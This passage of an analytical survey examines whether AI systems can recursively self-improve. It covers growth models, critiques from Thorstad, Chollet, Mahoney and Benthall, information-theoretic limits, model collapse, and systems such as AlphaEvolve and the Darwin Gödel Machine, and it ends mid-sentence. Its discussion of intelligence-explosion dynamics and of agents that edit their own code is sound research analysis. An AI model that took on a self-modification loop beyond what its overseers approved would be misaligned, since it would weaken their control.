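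In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares EURISKO's discoveries to bonds that pay little interest, since each one helped only slightly in finding the next. He thinks the program lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge hand-written collection of common-sense knowledge, which suggests he blamed a shortage of facts. EURISKO's history fits both explanations.

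The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, runs a program for its task alongside another that searches for proofs. It rewrites its code only when the search proves that the rewrite will bring more reward than leaving the code alone and searching further. A rewrite can replace any part of the machine, including the proof search. Hutter's 2002 algorithm also searches for proofs, but it never changes its proof search.

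This rules out harmful changes, provided that the machine's assumptions about itself and the world are true. But the machine could run for centuries without finding a proof, and some useful rewrites may have no proof at all. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover how large each improvement is or how soon it comes. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) notes that practical systems have given up such proofs and rely on statistical estimates and tests.

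### Yudkowsky's three scenarios

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky illustrates the returns on cognitive reinvestment with a nuclear pile. Its multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round of fission. If the factor is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. He describes three corresponding scenarios for AI:

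- **Fizzle (below 1).** Useful discoveries are so hard to find that performance rises only with the logarithm of the work. Using logarithms to base 10, 1,000 units of work return 3 units. Reinvesting those makes 1,003 units of work, which return 3.0013, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.
- **Combustion (slightly above 1).** AI gradually takes over more of the work in a world economy that already grows exponentially. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
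- **Explosion (well above 1).** AI reinvests its gains in faster processors and better algorithms for its own thinking, and soon leaves human growth rates behind.

Yudkowsky defends the explosion scenario with evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence did not become exponentially harder to improve. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. The evidence counts against the fizzle scenario, at least for brains of that size. But natural selection did not become a better designer as brains grew, so the evidence bears on how hard the improvements were to find, not on how much a more intelligent designer would help. It is also subject to a selection effect, because humans can only look back on a lineage that succeeded.

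### The growth equation

A common way to model these possibilities is

dI/dt = c × I^k.

I is intelligence on some scale, dI/dt is how fast it increases, and c is a constant that sets the initial speed. The exponent k measures the strength of the feedback. When I doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2^k. The table shows how long growth takes if intelligence starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year.

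| k | Effect of doubling I on the speed | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 4 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Halves it | 15 | 75 | 5 million |
| 0 | None | 10 | 30 | 9,990 |
| 0.5 | Multiplies it by 1.4 | 8.3 | 20 | 612 |
| 1 | Doubles it | 6.9 | 13.9 | 69 |
| 2 | Quadruples it | 5 | 7.5 | 9.99 |

When k is 1, growth is exponential. When k is below 1, growth is slower than exponential but never stops. When k is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. For k = 2, the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which becomes infinite in year 10.

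Hardly anyone expects a real quantity such as intelligence to become infinite. A growth curve that predicts infinity can still describe a process well for a long time before failing badly. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes a 1960 model that fitted past population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

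The exponent k depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long the round takes. If the gain per round is proportional to I^a and the length of a round is proportional to 1/I^b, then k = a + b. The proportionality thesis sets a = 1, so if rounds have constant length, k = 1 and growth is exponential. For k to exceed 1, the gains must grow faster than I or the rounds must get shorter as I increases.

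### How long each round takes

The first nuclear pile had a multiplication factor of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky explains that the reaction was slow because it depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the factor had been 1.0006 without them, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,160 rounds of fission in both cases, so the difference in speed comes entirely from how long each round takes.

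Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, makes the length of each round, which he calls the generation time, central to the theory. If every round takes at least a month, there are at most twelve rounds in a year, so intelligence is still finite at the end of the year, however large the gain in each round. A singularity requires rounds to shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on never total more than two years, whereas the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit. If rounds shrink fast enough, even adding the same small amount of intelligence each time produces a singularity.

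Chalmers gives an example in which each generation of AI takes two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. In calendar time, the rounds take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years.

Suppose, however, that machines can't become more than 1,024 times as fast. They reach that speed after ten rounds, just before the end of the fourth year, with 2.59 times their original intelligence. Each later round takes about 17 hours, so forty more take about a month and raise intelligence to 117 times its starting level. The limit on speed removes the singularity, but intelligence still grows exponentially and extremely fast.

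Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. A program can redesign the software around a language model in seconds, but improvements confined to that software would probably soon run out. Better methods for a model's main training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would begin as an exponential at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortens generation times, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off.

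He also warns against inferring a singularity from a short record. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but the same pattern could continue forever without the measure becoming infinite at any date. Progress could still be fast without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and had no other effect, each year would bring a decade of progress.

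### When discoveries get harder

In his 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, Chollet treats science as an example of recursive self-improvement. Science produces computers, instruments and methods that make further science easier, yet by his account it advances at a roughly steady pace. He judges that physics progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although the number of researchers was doubling every 15 to 20 years. He attributes the lack of acceleration to bottlenecks, including harder discoveries, longer training and the difficulty of coordinating more people.

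Thorstad's figures support the same conclusion. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. Replacing human researchers with machines would not make the remaining problems easier to solve.

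Yudkowsky had already responded to such comparisons by arguing that people reinvested the gains from science, agriculture and computers, but could not reinvest them in larger or faster brains. An AI could, so its feedback may be stronger than any in the history of science. This is a reasonable point about k, but it does not show that the feedback will be strong enough to offset any increase in the difficulty of discoveries.

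The balance between the two effects is easy to calculate. Suppose each step of progress needs twice as much research as the last, as it would if progress stayed steady while the workforce doubled. A self-improving system has to supply the extra research from its own gains:

- If each step lets it do 1.5 times as much research, every step takes a third longer than the one before.
- If each step lets it do twice as much, the pace stays constant.
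- If each step lets it do three times as much, every step takes two-thirds as long as the one before.

Thorstad's chip figures meet this test for acceleration. Chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in research means each doubling needed about 14 per cent more research than the last. If AI systems did all of that research, and twice as many could run after each doubling, each doubling would take about 57 per cent as long as the one before.

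Ord discusses a formula from economics that covers such cases. When the quantity being improved is the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, and the amount of computing power stays fixed,

k = 1 + λ − β.

Here λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, and less if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β. The chip example has the same structure, with λ at 1 and β at about 0.19, which makes k about 1.8.

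This calculation counts only research labour. Chips also need factories that cost billions of dollars, and Thorstad notes that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. His argument about bottlenecks is therefore harder to answer than the one about ideas. If a tenth of the work stays slow, the whole can speed up at most tenfold, as in the AI project that needed people for 10 of its 100 days. Such a bottleneck would rule out growth by many orders of magnitude, which Thorstad argues against, but it would still allow Ord's decade of progress every year.

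Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

At least for chess and Go, whether improvement looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Ord points out that the Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, is logarithmic. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. The choice of scale matters less if researchers directly measure how much sooner a better system can produce the next improvement.

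Thorstad also criticizes the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argues that a small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of a field, when discoveries were easiest, so it can't show that proportional gains would continue through many rounds. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines. Both criticisms seem right, but they leave the thesis without good support rather than refute it. The chip figures also show that discoveries can get harder while the conditions for compounding still hold.

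### Benthall on the limits of self-modification

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the speed of self-improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) objects that Bostrom doesn't consider what happens if recalcitrance rises with intelligence.

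Suppose the effort equals the system's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays at 10, intelligence grows at a rate of I/10, which is exponential. If recalcitrance is instead 5 + 5I, it is also 10 when I is 1, but the rate is 4/25, or 0.16, at I = 4 and 99/500, or 0.198, at I = 99. The rate never reaches 0.2, so growth approaches a straight line, and k in the growth equation falls from 1 to 0.

To argue that recalcitrance would in fact be high, Benthall considers prediction, which he takes to be part of intelligence in any field. An ideal predictor starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and updates it by Bayes' theorem as data arrive. Such a system can improve in four ways:

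- **Accuracy.** It can calculate the update more exactly, until the calculation is perfect.
- **Speed.** It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior.** It could begin with better assumptions, but without data it has no way of knowing which are better.
- **Data.** It can collect more informative data, but this depends on the world as well as on the system.

Suppose one machine part in 100 is faulty, and a test catches 90 per cent of faulty parts but also flags 10 per cent of sound ones. After one positive result, the chance that the part is faulty is about 8 per cent. A system that calculates this correctly can't get closer to the truth by rewriting its code. A second positive result raises the chance to 45 per cent if the test's errors are independent.

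Benthall concludes that a system trying to become more intelligent would mainly need better data and faster hardware, though he accepts that his argument is not decisive. Its weakness is that real systems are far from updating perfectly. Updating exactly over many hypotheses usually takes far too much computation, so better algorithms could bring large gains before reaching that limit. An AI can also design its successor's prior using data it already has, and a more intelligent system may choose more informative experiments, which would make the recalcitrance of data depend partly on intelligence. Whether a system can learn anything new without outside data is a separate question about information.

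### Does a system need a model of itself?

In their July 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues propose another condition for sustained self-improvement. They begin with John von Neumann, who studied how a machine could build a copy of itself. He thought that machines above a critical level of complexity could build others at least as complex as themselves, while those below it could build only simpler ones.

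A machine that copies itself needs a description of itself, but a description that included everything would have to include itself, and so on forever. Von Neumann solved this by storing a description of only the working part and using it twice. The machine first follows the description to build a new working part, then copies the description into the new machine. A version of Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs can obtain their own text in a similar way.

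Zhang and colleagues use this result to construct a program that simulates itself to plan changes to its own code. They call this ability introspection, and prove that such a program could modify any part of itself. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a given change is an improvement. They hypothesize that language models need something similar to introspection to improve without outside help, and that without it self-improvement will be partial, dependent on outside support or likely to make the system worse. They judge that current models have only "quasi-introspection", because nothing shows that they have complete access to, or control over, their own workings.

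Zhang and colleagues argue by analogy with von Neumann's machines and present the threshold as a hypothesis. A complete self-description is not enough for compounding, since a compiler has its entire source code and still stops improving. Improvement doesn't always need a self-model either, because evolution produced more capable animals by testing variations in the environment, but the paper's claim covers only complete, autonomous self-improvement. An AI that trains a successor with a new design may benefit more from a good model of the successor than from one of itself.

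A self-model may be most useful for guiding a system's search for improvements. If one change in 100 helps, a system that tries changes at random needs 100 tests on average to find a helpful one. A self-model that raises the success rate to one in 10 cuts the average to 10 tests. This tenfold gain would compound only if the self-model kept improving, but each new version of the system may be larger and harder to model than the last.

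### What to measure

The symbol I stands for something different under each view of intelligence, so the evidence needed to estimate k differs too.

| View of intelligence | What I would measure | What k would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| A simple procedure repeated many times | Useful computation per second | How much faster a system can increase computing power or efficiency when it has more of them |
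| Guided search | How few candidates a system has to test | Whether new heuristics help it find more heuristics, and how long each test takes |
| Success across environments | Average reward over a broad sample of tasks | Whether higher scores bring better AI design, with gains shrinking near the maximum score |
| Efficient learning | Skill gained per unit of experience | How many fewer experiments each version needs to build the next |
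| Something no procedure can achieve | Only the abilities that machines can have | How much of AI research still needs people |

These measures can give different values of k for the same system. Suppose a system's optimisation power, on Yudkowsky's scale, rises by one bit a year. Measured in bits, it improves at a constant rate, so k is 0. But the number of random tries needed to match its results doubles each year, so by that measure it grows exponentially and k is 1. Ord shows that taking logarithms does not affect whether growth reaches a singularity. But some measures can become infinite without the system having extraordinary abilities. If a system stops making mistakes on a set of routine tasks, its average time between failures on those tasks becomes infinite, though it may still fail at harder ones.

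## Whether a closed loop can learn anything new

The growth equation relates the speed of improvement to intelligence but leaves out where the improvements come from. Critics have long argued that a closed loop, which receives no data, measurement or correction from outside, can only rearrange what it started with. If they are right, such a loop would stop improving however strong its feedback was.

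### The bootstrap fallacy

Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that many AI researchers dismissed the idea that a machine could go on improving itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy", after decades in which learning programs improved for a while and then stalled. EURISKO was a common example of such a program.

Hall also considers a more general argument, because past failures don't show that every possible program must stall. Every learner needs a bias, or assumptions about which patterns to expect. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower, so any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited. Hall replies that a community of learners can try many biases and keep those that fit some part of reality. He thinks the scientific community has done this, with no apparent limit on what it can learn, and that machines with human-level intelligence could form a similar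 community.

Science is not a closed loop, however, because scientists can discard a bad theory when experiments contradict it. Evolution, Hall's other possible example, tests every organism in its environment. His examples are good evidence that open-ended improvement is possible for systems with access to the world, but they don't answer the objection to closed loops.

### Mahoney's bound

The computer scientist Matthew Mahoney looked for a mathematical version of the objection. His *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008) gives as one argument against recursive self-improvement that a Turing machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity. He soon made this argument more exact in a paper that Yampolskiy summarises.

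Mahoney considers a sequence of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each program outputs the next, each does better than the one before at some fixed goal, and none receives anything from outside. Anyone who has P₁ can then reproduce Pₙ by following three instructions:

1. Start with P₁.
2. Run the current program to get its successor.
3. Repeat step 2 until there have been n − 1 replacements.

These instructions are the same for every sequence, so a complete description of Pₙ needs only P₁, the number n and a fixed number of extra bits, c:

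K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + about log₂ n + c.

Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. The Kolmogorov complexity of the millionth version can therefore exceed that of the first by only about 20 bits plus the constant, and that of the billionth by about 30. By comparison, a ten-megabyte program has 80 million bits. The millionth version may be far longer than the first, but Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest program that produces it.

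The derivation holds even if the system rewrites all of its code. It fails once the system receives input, because the instructions then have to include that input. If each version learned from 1,000 unpredictable bits of test results, a million versions could accumulate a billion bits.

In a message quoted by Denis (2008) in *Re: A model of RSI*, Mahoney stipulates that recursive self-improvement (RSI) uses no external information that was unavailable at the start. By that standard, evolution and machine learning are not RSI. Mahoney also concedes there that, under his definitions, a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program that gives better results when it runs for longer.

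Yampolskiy takes the bound to imply that a self-improving system could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is true of facts that don't follow from what the system started with, but it doesn't determine how capable the system can become.

### Low complexity and high ability

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that Kolmogorov complexity has little to do with ability. He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, makes them compete and prints the winner. The winner might be extremely sophisticated, yet by this measure it is no more complex than the program that produced it. A few million random changes to its genes would greatly increase its complexity but probably kill it.

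A program's complexity limits its ability in one respect. If a program can solve the halting problem for all programs up to some size, that size can exceed the solver's own complexity by at most a small constant. Yudkowsky points out that a more complex program doesn't necessarily solve more problems, since storing random bits also makes a program more complex. In practice, he expects solvers to fail long before this limit.

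Kurzweil's perfect chess program has low Kolmogorov complexity. It would fit on a few pages, including the rules of chess, but would take billions of years to choose its first move. A program that found the same move in a second could have almost the same complexity and be far more useful.

Training can produce some of that speed without games from outside the program, as it did for AlphaZero. Such a program normally makes random choices during training, but a computer can generate them from a short formula and a starting number. The rules of the game, the training program and the starting number are then enough to reproduce every weight in the final network.

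The bound does not account for this kind of progress because Kolmogorov complexity leaves out running time. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* accepts that a machine can only build machines it could simulate, but adds that the new machine may run much faster than the simulation.

Accounting for running time also refutes a supposed proof that RSI is impossible. In Yampolskiy's version, if a program that can't solve a problem could rewrite itself into one that can, the rewriting would be part of the original program's solution, so the original could solve the problem after all. This is no contradiction if "can solve" means solving within a time limit. A program may fail to solve a problem in an hour, spend a week rewriting itself, and then solve that problem and many similar ones in an hour each.

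### What processing can't add

The second mathematical form of the objection comes from information theory. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average. The data-processing inequality applies when Z is the result of processing Y and has no other connection with X:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

For example, suppose exactly one of eight compounds cures a disease, and each is equally likely to be the one. Identifying it takes 3 bits of information. A trial then shows that the cure is among the first four, which provides 1 bit. An AI system with no other relevant knowledge could write a million pages about the trial and train a successor on them, but the successor would still have four equally likely candidates, because the pages would contain no new information about the cure.

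In chess, by contrast, the rules determine the best move. A player who knows the rules has all the information about that move before the first game, so the inequality does not limit how well the player can learn to play.

Having information is different from being able to use it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate the difference with a list of n digits that are all 0 except for a single 1. The list fixes the position of the 1. But a learner who has time to read only b of the digits gains, on average,

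log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits.

Reading none of the eight digits in the list gives 0 bits, reading four gives 2 bits on average, and reading seven gives all 3. The list contains 3 bits however many digits are read. Factoring is similar because a large number determines its factors, but finding them can take enormous computation.

Zenil and colleagues also tested this experimentally. They chose 48 hidden rules from a list of 11,250, each of which generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, and gave several methods the first 16 digits of each sequence. A method that searched the list and averaged the predictions of every rule that fitted those digits got 74.8 per cent of the next 64 right. A small transformer trained on the same 16 digits got 54.4 per cent, while guessing would get about 50. The search had a large advantage because its list was certain to contain the right rule, but the result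 still shows how much more a suitable method can get out of the same data.

### When a model trains on its own output

Zenil and colleagues' main argument concerns a language model that trains a successor only to reproduce its own output. Let Q be the model's probabilities and R the successor's. The successor's average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the model's output, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor's distribution R is from the model's distribution Q. It is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the model.

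Suppose the model continues a sentence with "tea" 60 per cent of the time and "coffee" 40 per cent, while real speakers say "tea" 70 per cent of the time. A successor trained on the model's output has a loss of 0.971 bits per word if it copies the 60–40 split and 1.004 if it moves to the correct 70–30 split, so the training penalises it for matching real speakers.

In practice, the successor trains on a finite sample, so it may be worse than a copy. If the model uses a rare word 1 per cent of the time, a sample of 100 words has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out. A successor that matches the sample exactly gives that word a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover the word. Researchers call this deterioration over generations model collapse.

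Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two words drawn at random are different. If each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N words, that chance shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With samples of 100 words, half the diversity is gone after 69 generations, and eventually a single word remains. Neural networks don't simply copy frequencies, so this calculation explains one cause of collapse but doesn't predict how fast a real model would deteriorate.

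Mixing in real data changes the outcome. If a share α of the next generation's training comes from the real distribution P, then

Q(t+1) = αP + (1 − α)Q(t),

and the gap between the model and reality shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. The table follows the model that starts 10 percentage points away from the real frequency of "tea", ignoring sampling errors.

| Share of real data in successive generations | Gap after 10 generations | After 100 | Eventually |
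|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/10 every time | 3.5 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5 |

In the third row, the share of real data falls towards zero, but the model still reaches the truth because the sum of the shares grows without limit. In the fourth row, the shares add up to less than 1, so half of the original error never goes away. The proportion of synthetic data at any one moment therefore doesn't determine whether a model collapses.

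Developers can also add synthetic data to their original data instead of replacing it. Zenil and colleagues cite work in which this prevented the deterioration that replacement caused. Each generation still trains on the original data's rare words and events, which preserves information that copying would lose. But the model can't learn more about the world from the original data than that data contains.

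### What an independent check adds

Zenil and colleagues also compared closed and open loops on their 48 hidden rules. A program started with eight digits of each sequence and went through 14 rounds. In the closed loop, each round added a digit that the program had predicted. In the two open loops, each round added a true digit, either at a random position or where the program's prediction was most uncertain.

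| Loop | Later digits predicted correctly (%) | Hidden rules found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 53.8 | 2.1 |
| True digit at a random position | 99.0 | 87.5 |
| True digit where most uncertain | 100 | 100 |

All three loops were fully consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so the program couldn't have detected the closed loop's failure by checking its own consistency.

The result is less surprising than it looks, because singling out one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits and the closed loop never had more than eight. The researchers' "verifier" supplied up to 14 more bits, so it provided data as well as judging answers. The experiment illustrates the data-processing inequality well but doesn't show how much a system could gain from a check that only accepts or rejects its work.

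A check that doesn't depend on a learner's opinion can be enough for the learner to improve, whether or not the check counts as part of the system. In chess self-play, the rules determine who won whatever the player believes. Zenil and colleagues therefore don't count self-play as a closed loop. Mahoney would count the rules as part of the starting program and call the loop closed. Both would agree that the player improves even though no new information arrives after the start.

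A language model's own answers can also serve as a test, for a while. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, studied R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model writes questions and another answers each several times. The most common answer counts as correct, and both copies train on the results. They ran this loop for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion weights and tested the model on 500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each.

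| Round | Attempts correct (%) | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts (%) | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.4 |

The model improved until round 4 and then got much worse, as it relied on fewer and fewer ways of solving each problem. Wang and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five other methods.

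Voting probably explains much of this pattern. Suppose a model gets a question right 60 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise. The majority of 11 answers is then right about 75 per cent of the time, so training on the majority answer helps. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time, and training on it makes the model worse. Voting makes better use of what the model already knows, but it strengthens the model's mistakes on questions it usually gets wrong.

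To predict when a loop will stop helping, Wang and colleagues measure its "learnable information gain". They train a small language model on one round's text and test how much worse it predicts the next round's text. If its average loss is 2.0 on the old text and 2.3 on the new, the gain is 0.3. In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. A method that stops the loop when the gain stays low and gives more weight to unfamiliar text raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 53.6 per cent. Adding selected outside data afterwards raised it by another 2.1 points.

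The 11-point gain is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the model had read a great deal of human mathematics before the loop began. But learnable information gain measures how new the text is, not whether it is true, so a round of random symbols would score highly and teach the model nothing about mathematics.

### A test of 26 language models

Zenil and colleagues also asked whether language models predict as Solomonoff recommended, by giving more weight to simpler explanations. They listed 177,591 simple programs that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a block such as 01, and others calculate each digit from the previous one or two. The ideal predictor for this list would combine all the programs, halving each one's weight for every extra bit in its description.

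The researchers tested 26 versions of language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights. Each model read sequences of digits, and they recorded the probability it gave to each possible next digit. They compared these predictions with those of the Krichevsky-Trofimov code, a standard method that uses only how often each digit has appeared so far.

A predictor is one bit behind another if it gives the whole sequence half the probability, two bits behind if it gives a quarter, and so on. A mixture of predictors that gives the Krichevsky-Trofimov code a weight of 0.10 always gives a sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the code does, so it can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind. All 26 models had exceeded that limit after 24 digits of their worst sequences. The best was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. A deficit of 36.5 bits means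 that the model gave the sequence a probability about 100 billion times lower than the code did.

Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit settled about 7 to 13 bits behind it, while three others kept falling further behind. The researchers found no reliable effect of model size, and further training in instruction-following or reasoning made little difference.

These results are good evidence that the tested models lack this guarantee. They are weaker evidence about Solomonoff's method in general, because the limit of 3.32 bits depends on the chosen weight of 0.10. A mixture that gave the code a weight of 1/1,000 could fall 10 bits behind. The models also assigned some probability to symbols other than the three digits, and the researchers had to discard that portion, which was up to 83 per cent for one model.

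The test doesn't measure self-improvement, because no model in it trained a successor or changed its own code. A model that predicts digit sequences poorly might still write faster programs and check them. Zenil and colleagues argue that a self-improving system needs to propose explicit programs, equations or other mechanisms and test them independently, and they accept that a neural network could do so.

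### Mathematics, code and the empirical sciences

In mathematics, the axioms and rules of inference determine which theorems have proofs, and a proof checker needs no information from the world. A closed system could therefore prove theorems that no person has proved. Its main limit would be computation, as in chess. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind without senses would eventually meet problems it could never solve, but he thinks only an unimaginably large civilisation would reach that limit.

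Code is similar when an exact specification exists. A system can prove that a new sorting program is correct, or compare its output with a slower program's, and count the steps it takes. But the specification often depends on facts outside the computer, such as what customers want or how a machine part behaves. A closed loop can therefore make a program meet its specification better without detecting that the specification is wrong.

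The bounds matter most in the empirical sciences. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely explanations for a disease. An experiment with two possible outcomes supplies at most 1 bit of information, so finding the right explanation with certainty takes at least 10 experiments in the worst case. A researcher who tests one explanation at a time needs about 512 on average. A more intelligent researcher who can design experiments that rule out half of the remaining explanations needs only 10. In this example, greater intelligence can make research about fifty times more efficient, but it cannot guarantee an answer in nine experiments. A more intelligent researcher may also learn more from existing data, up to the limit of what those data contain.

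Only some AI research requires new data. An experiment that trains a model on stored data is a computation, so the code, the data and any random choices already fix its result. The bounds don't prevent a system from improving its training methods through such experiments. But testing whether the new model is better at treating patients requires information about patients, and if the stored data don't contain it, somebody has to collect it.

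## What self-improving systems have shown so far

Programs that change themselves at random seldom get far, because most random changes to a program break it. Language models make much better guesses, since they have read a great deal of working code. The best-known recent self-improving systems therefore share a design:

1. A language model reads an existing program and proposes a change to it.
2. A verifier runs the changed program and scores it.
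3. The system stores the new program with its score.
4. It chooses a stored program, usually favouring high scores, and starts again.

The loop is iteration because it repeats the same four steps. It is also guided search because the language model and the scores determine what the system tries next. It is recursive self-improvement only if its discoveries also make it better at discovering.

### AlphaEvolve

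*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system that Google DeepMind built for problems whose solutions a computer can score. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then puts a stored program into a prompt, along with earlier attempts and their scores, and one of two Gemini models writes an edit. The faster model suggests many ideas, and the stronger one occasionally suggests better ones. AlphaEvolve tests the edited program on easy cases first, and on harder ones only if the program does well.

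AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It did this by making 15 successive changes to a program that searches for such methods. The reduction grows with the size of the matrices, because the same method works on a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, each itself a matrix. Two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices need five levels of blocks, so the number of multiplications falls from 49^5, or about 282 million, to 48^5, or about 255 million.

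Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. The researchers published the answers, so other people can check them.

The results for Google's own computers rest on the company's measurements. One is a rule for assigning jobs to machines. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

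−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free, so m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The job goes to A. On B it would have left 36 gigabytes of memory with only 2 processors to use them. Novikov and colleagues report that this rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources on average.

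AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the code that trains Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, Gemini had helped to speed up its own training, though only slightly. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say that each round of feedback takes months. If every round took six months and cut the remaining training time by 1 per cent, halving the training time would take about 34 years. Faster training doesn't by itself make the next model better at proposing edits.

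During a run, the improvement operator hardly changes. The Gemini models and the scoring function stay fixed, although AlphaEvolve evolves some of the instructions in its own prompts. In comparison runs on matrix multiplication, results got worse when Novikov and colleagues turned off this prompt evolution, used only a small model, or gave the model the original program every time instead of its best descendants. The researchers show these results only as curves, averaged over three runs.

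AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals from smaller models, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. This fits the view that good guidance can replace a lot of search, but the designers also changed several other things. The design also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its developers' open version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

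### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs other than itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read, write and run programs. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays fixed, so the agent can change only the software around it, such as its tools and instructions. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which relies on proofs, this system relies on tests.

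The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. (In the runs on one benchmark, SWE-bench, the best agents then attempted another 140.)
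5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

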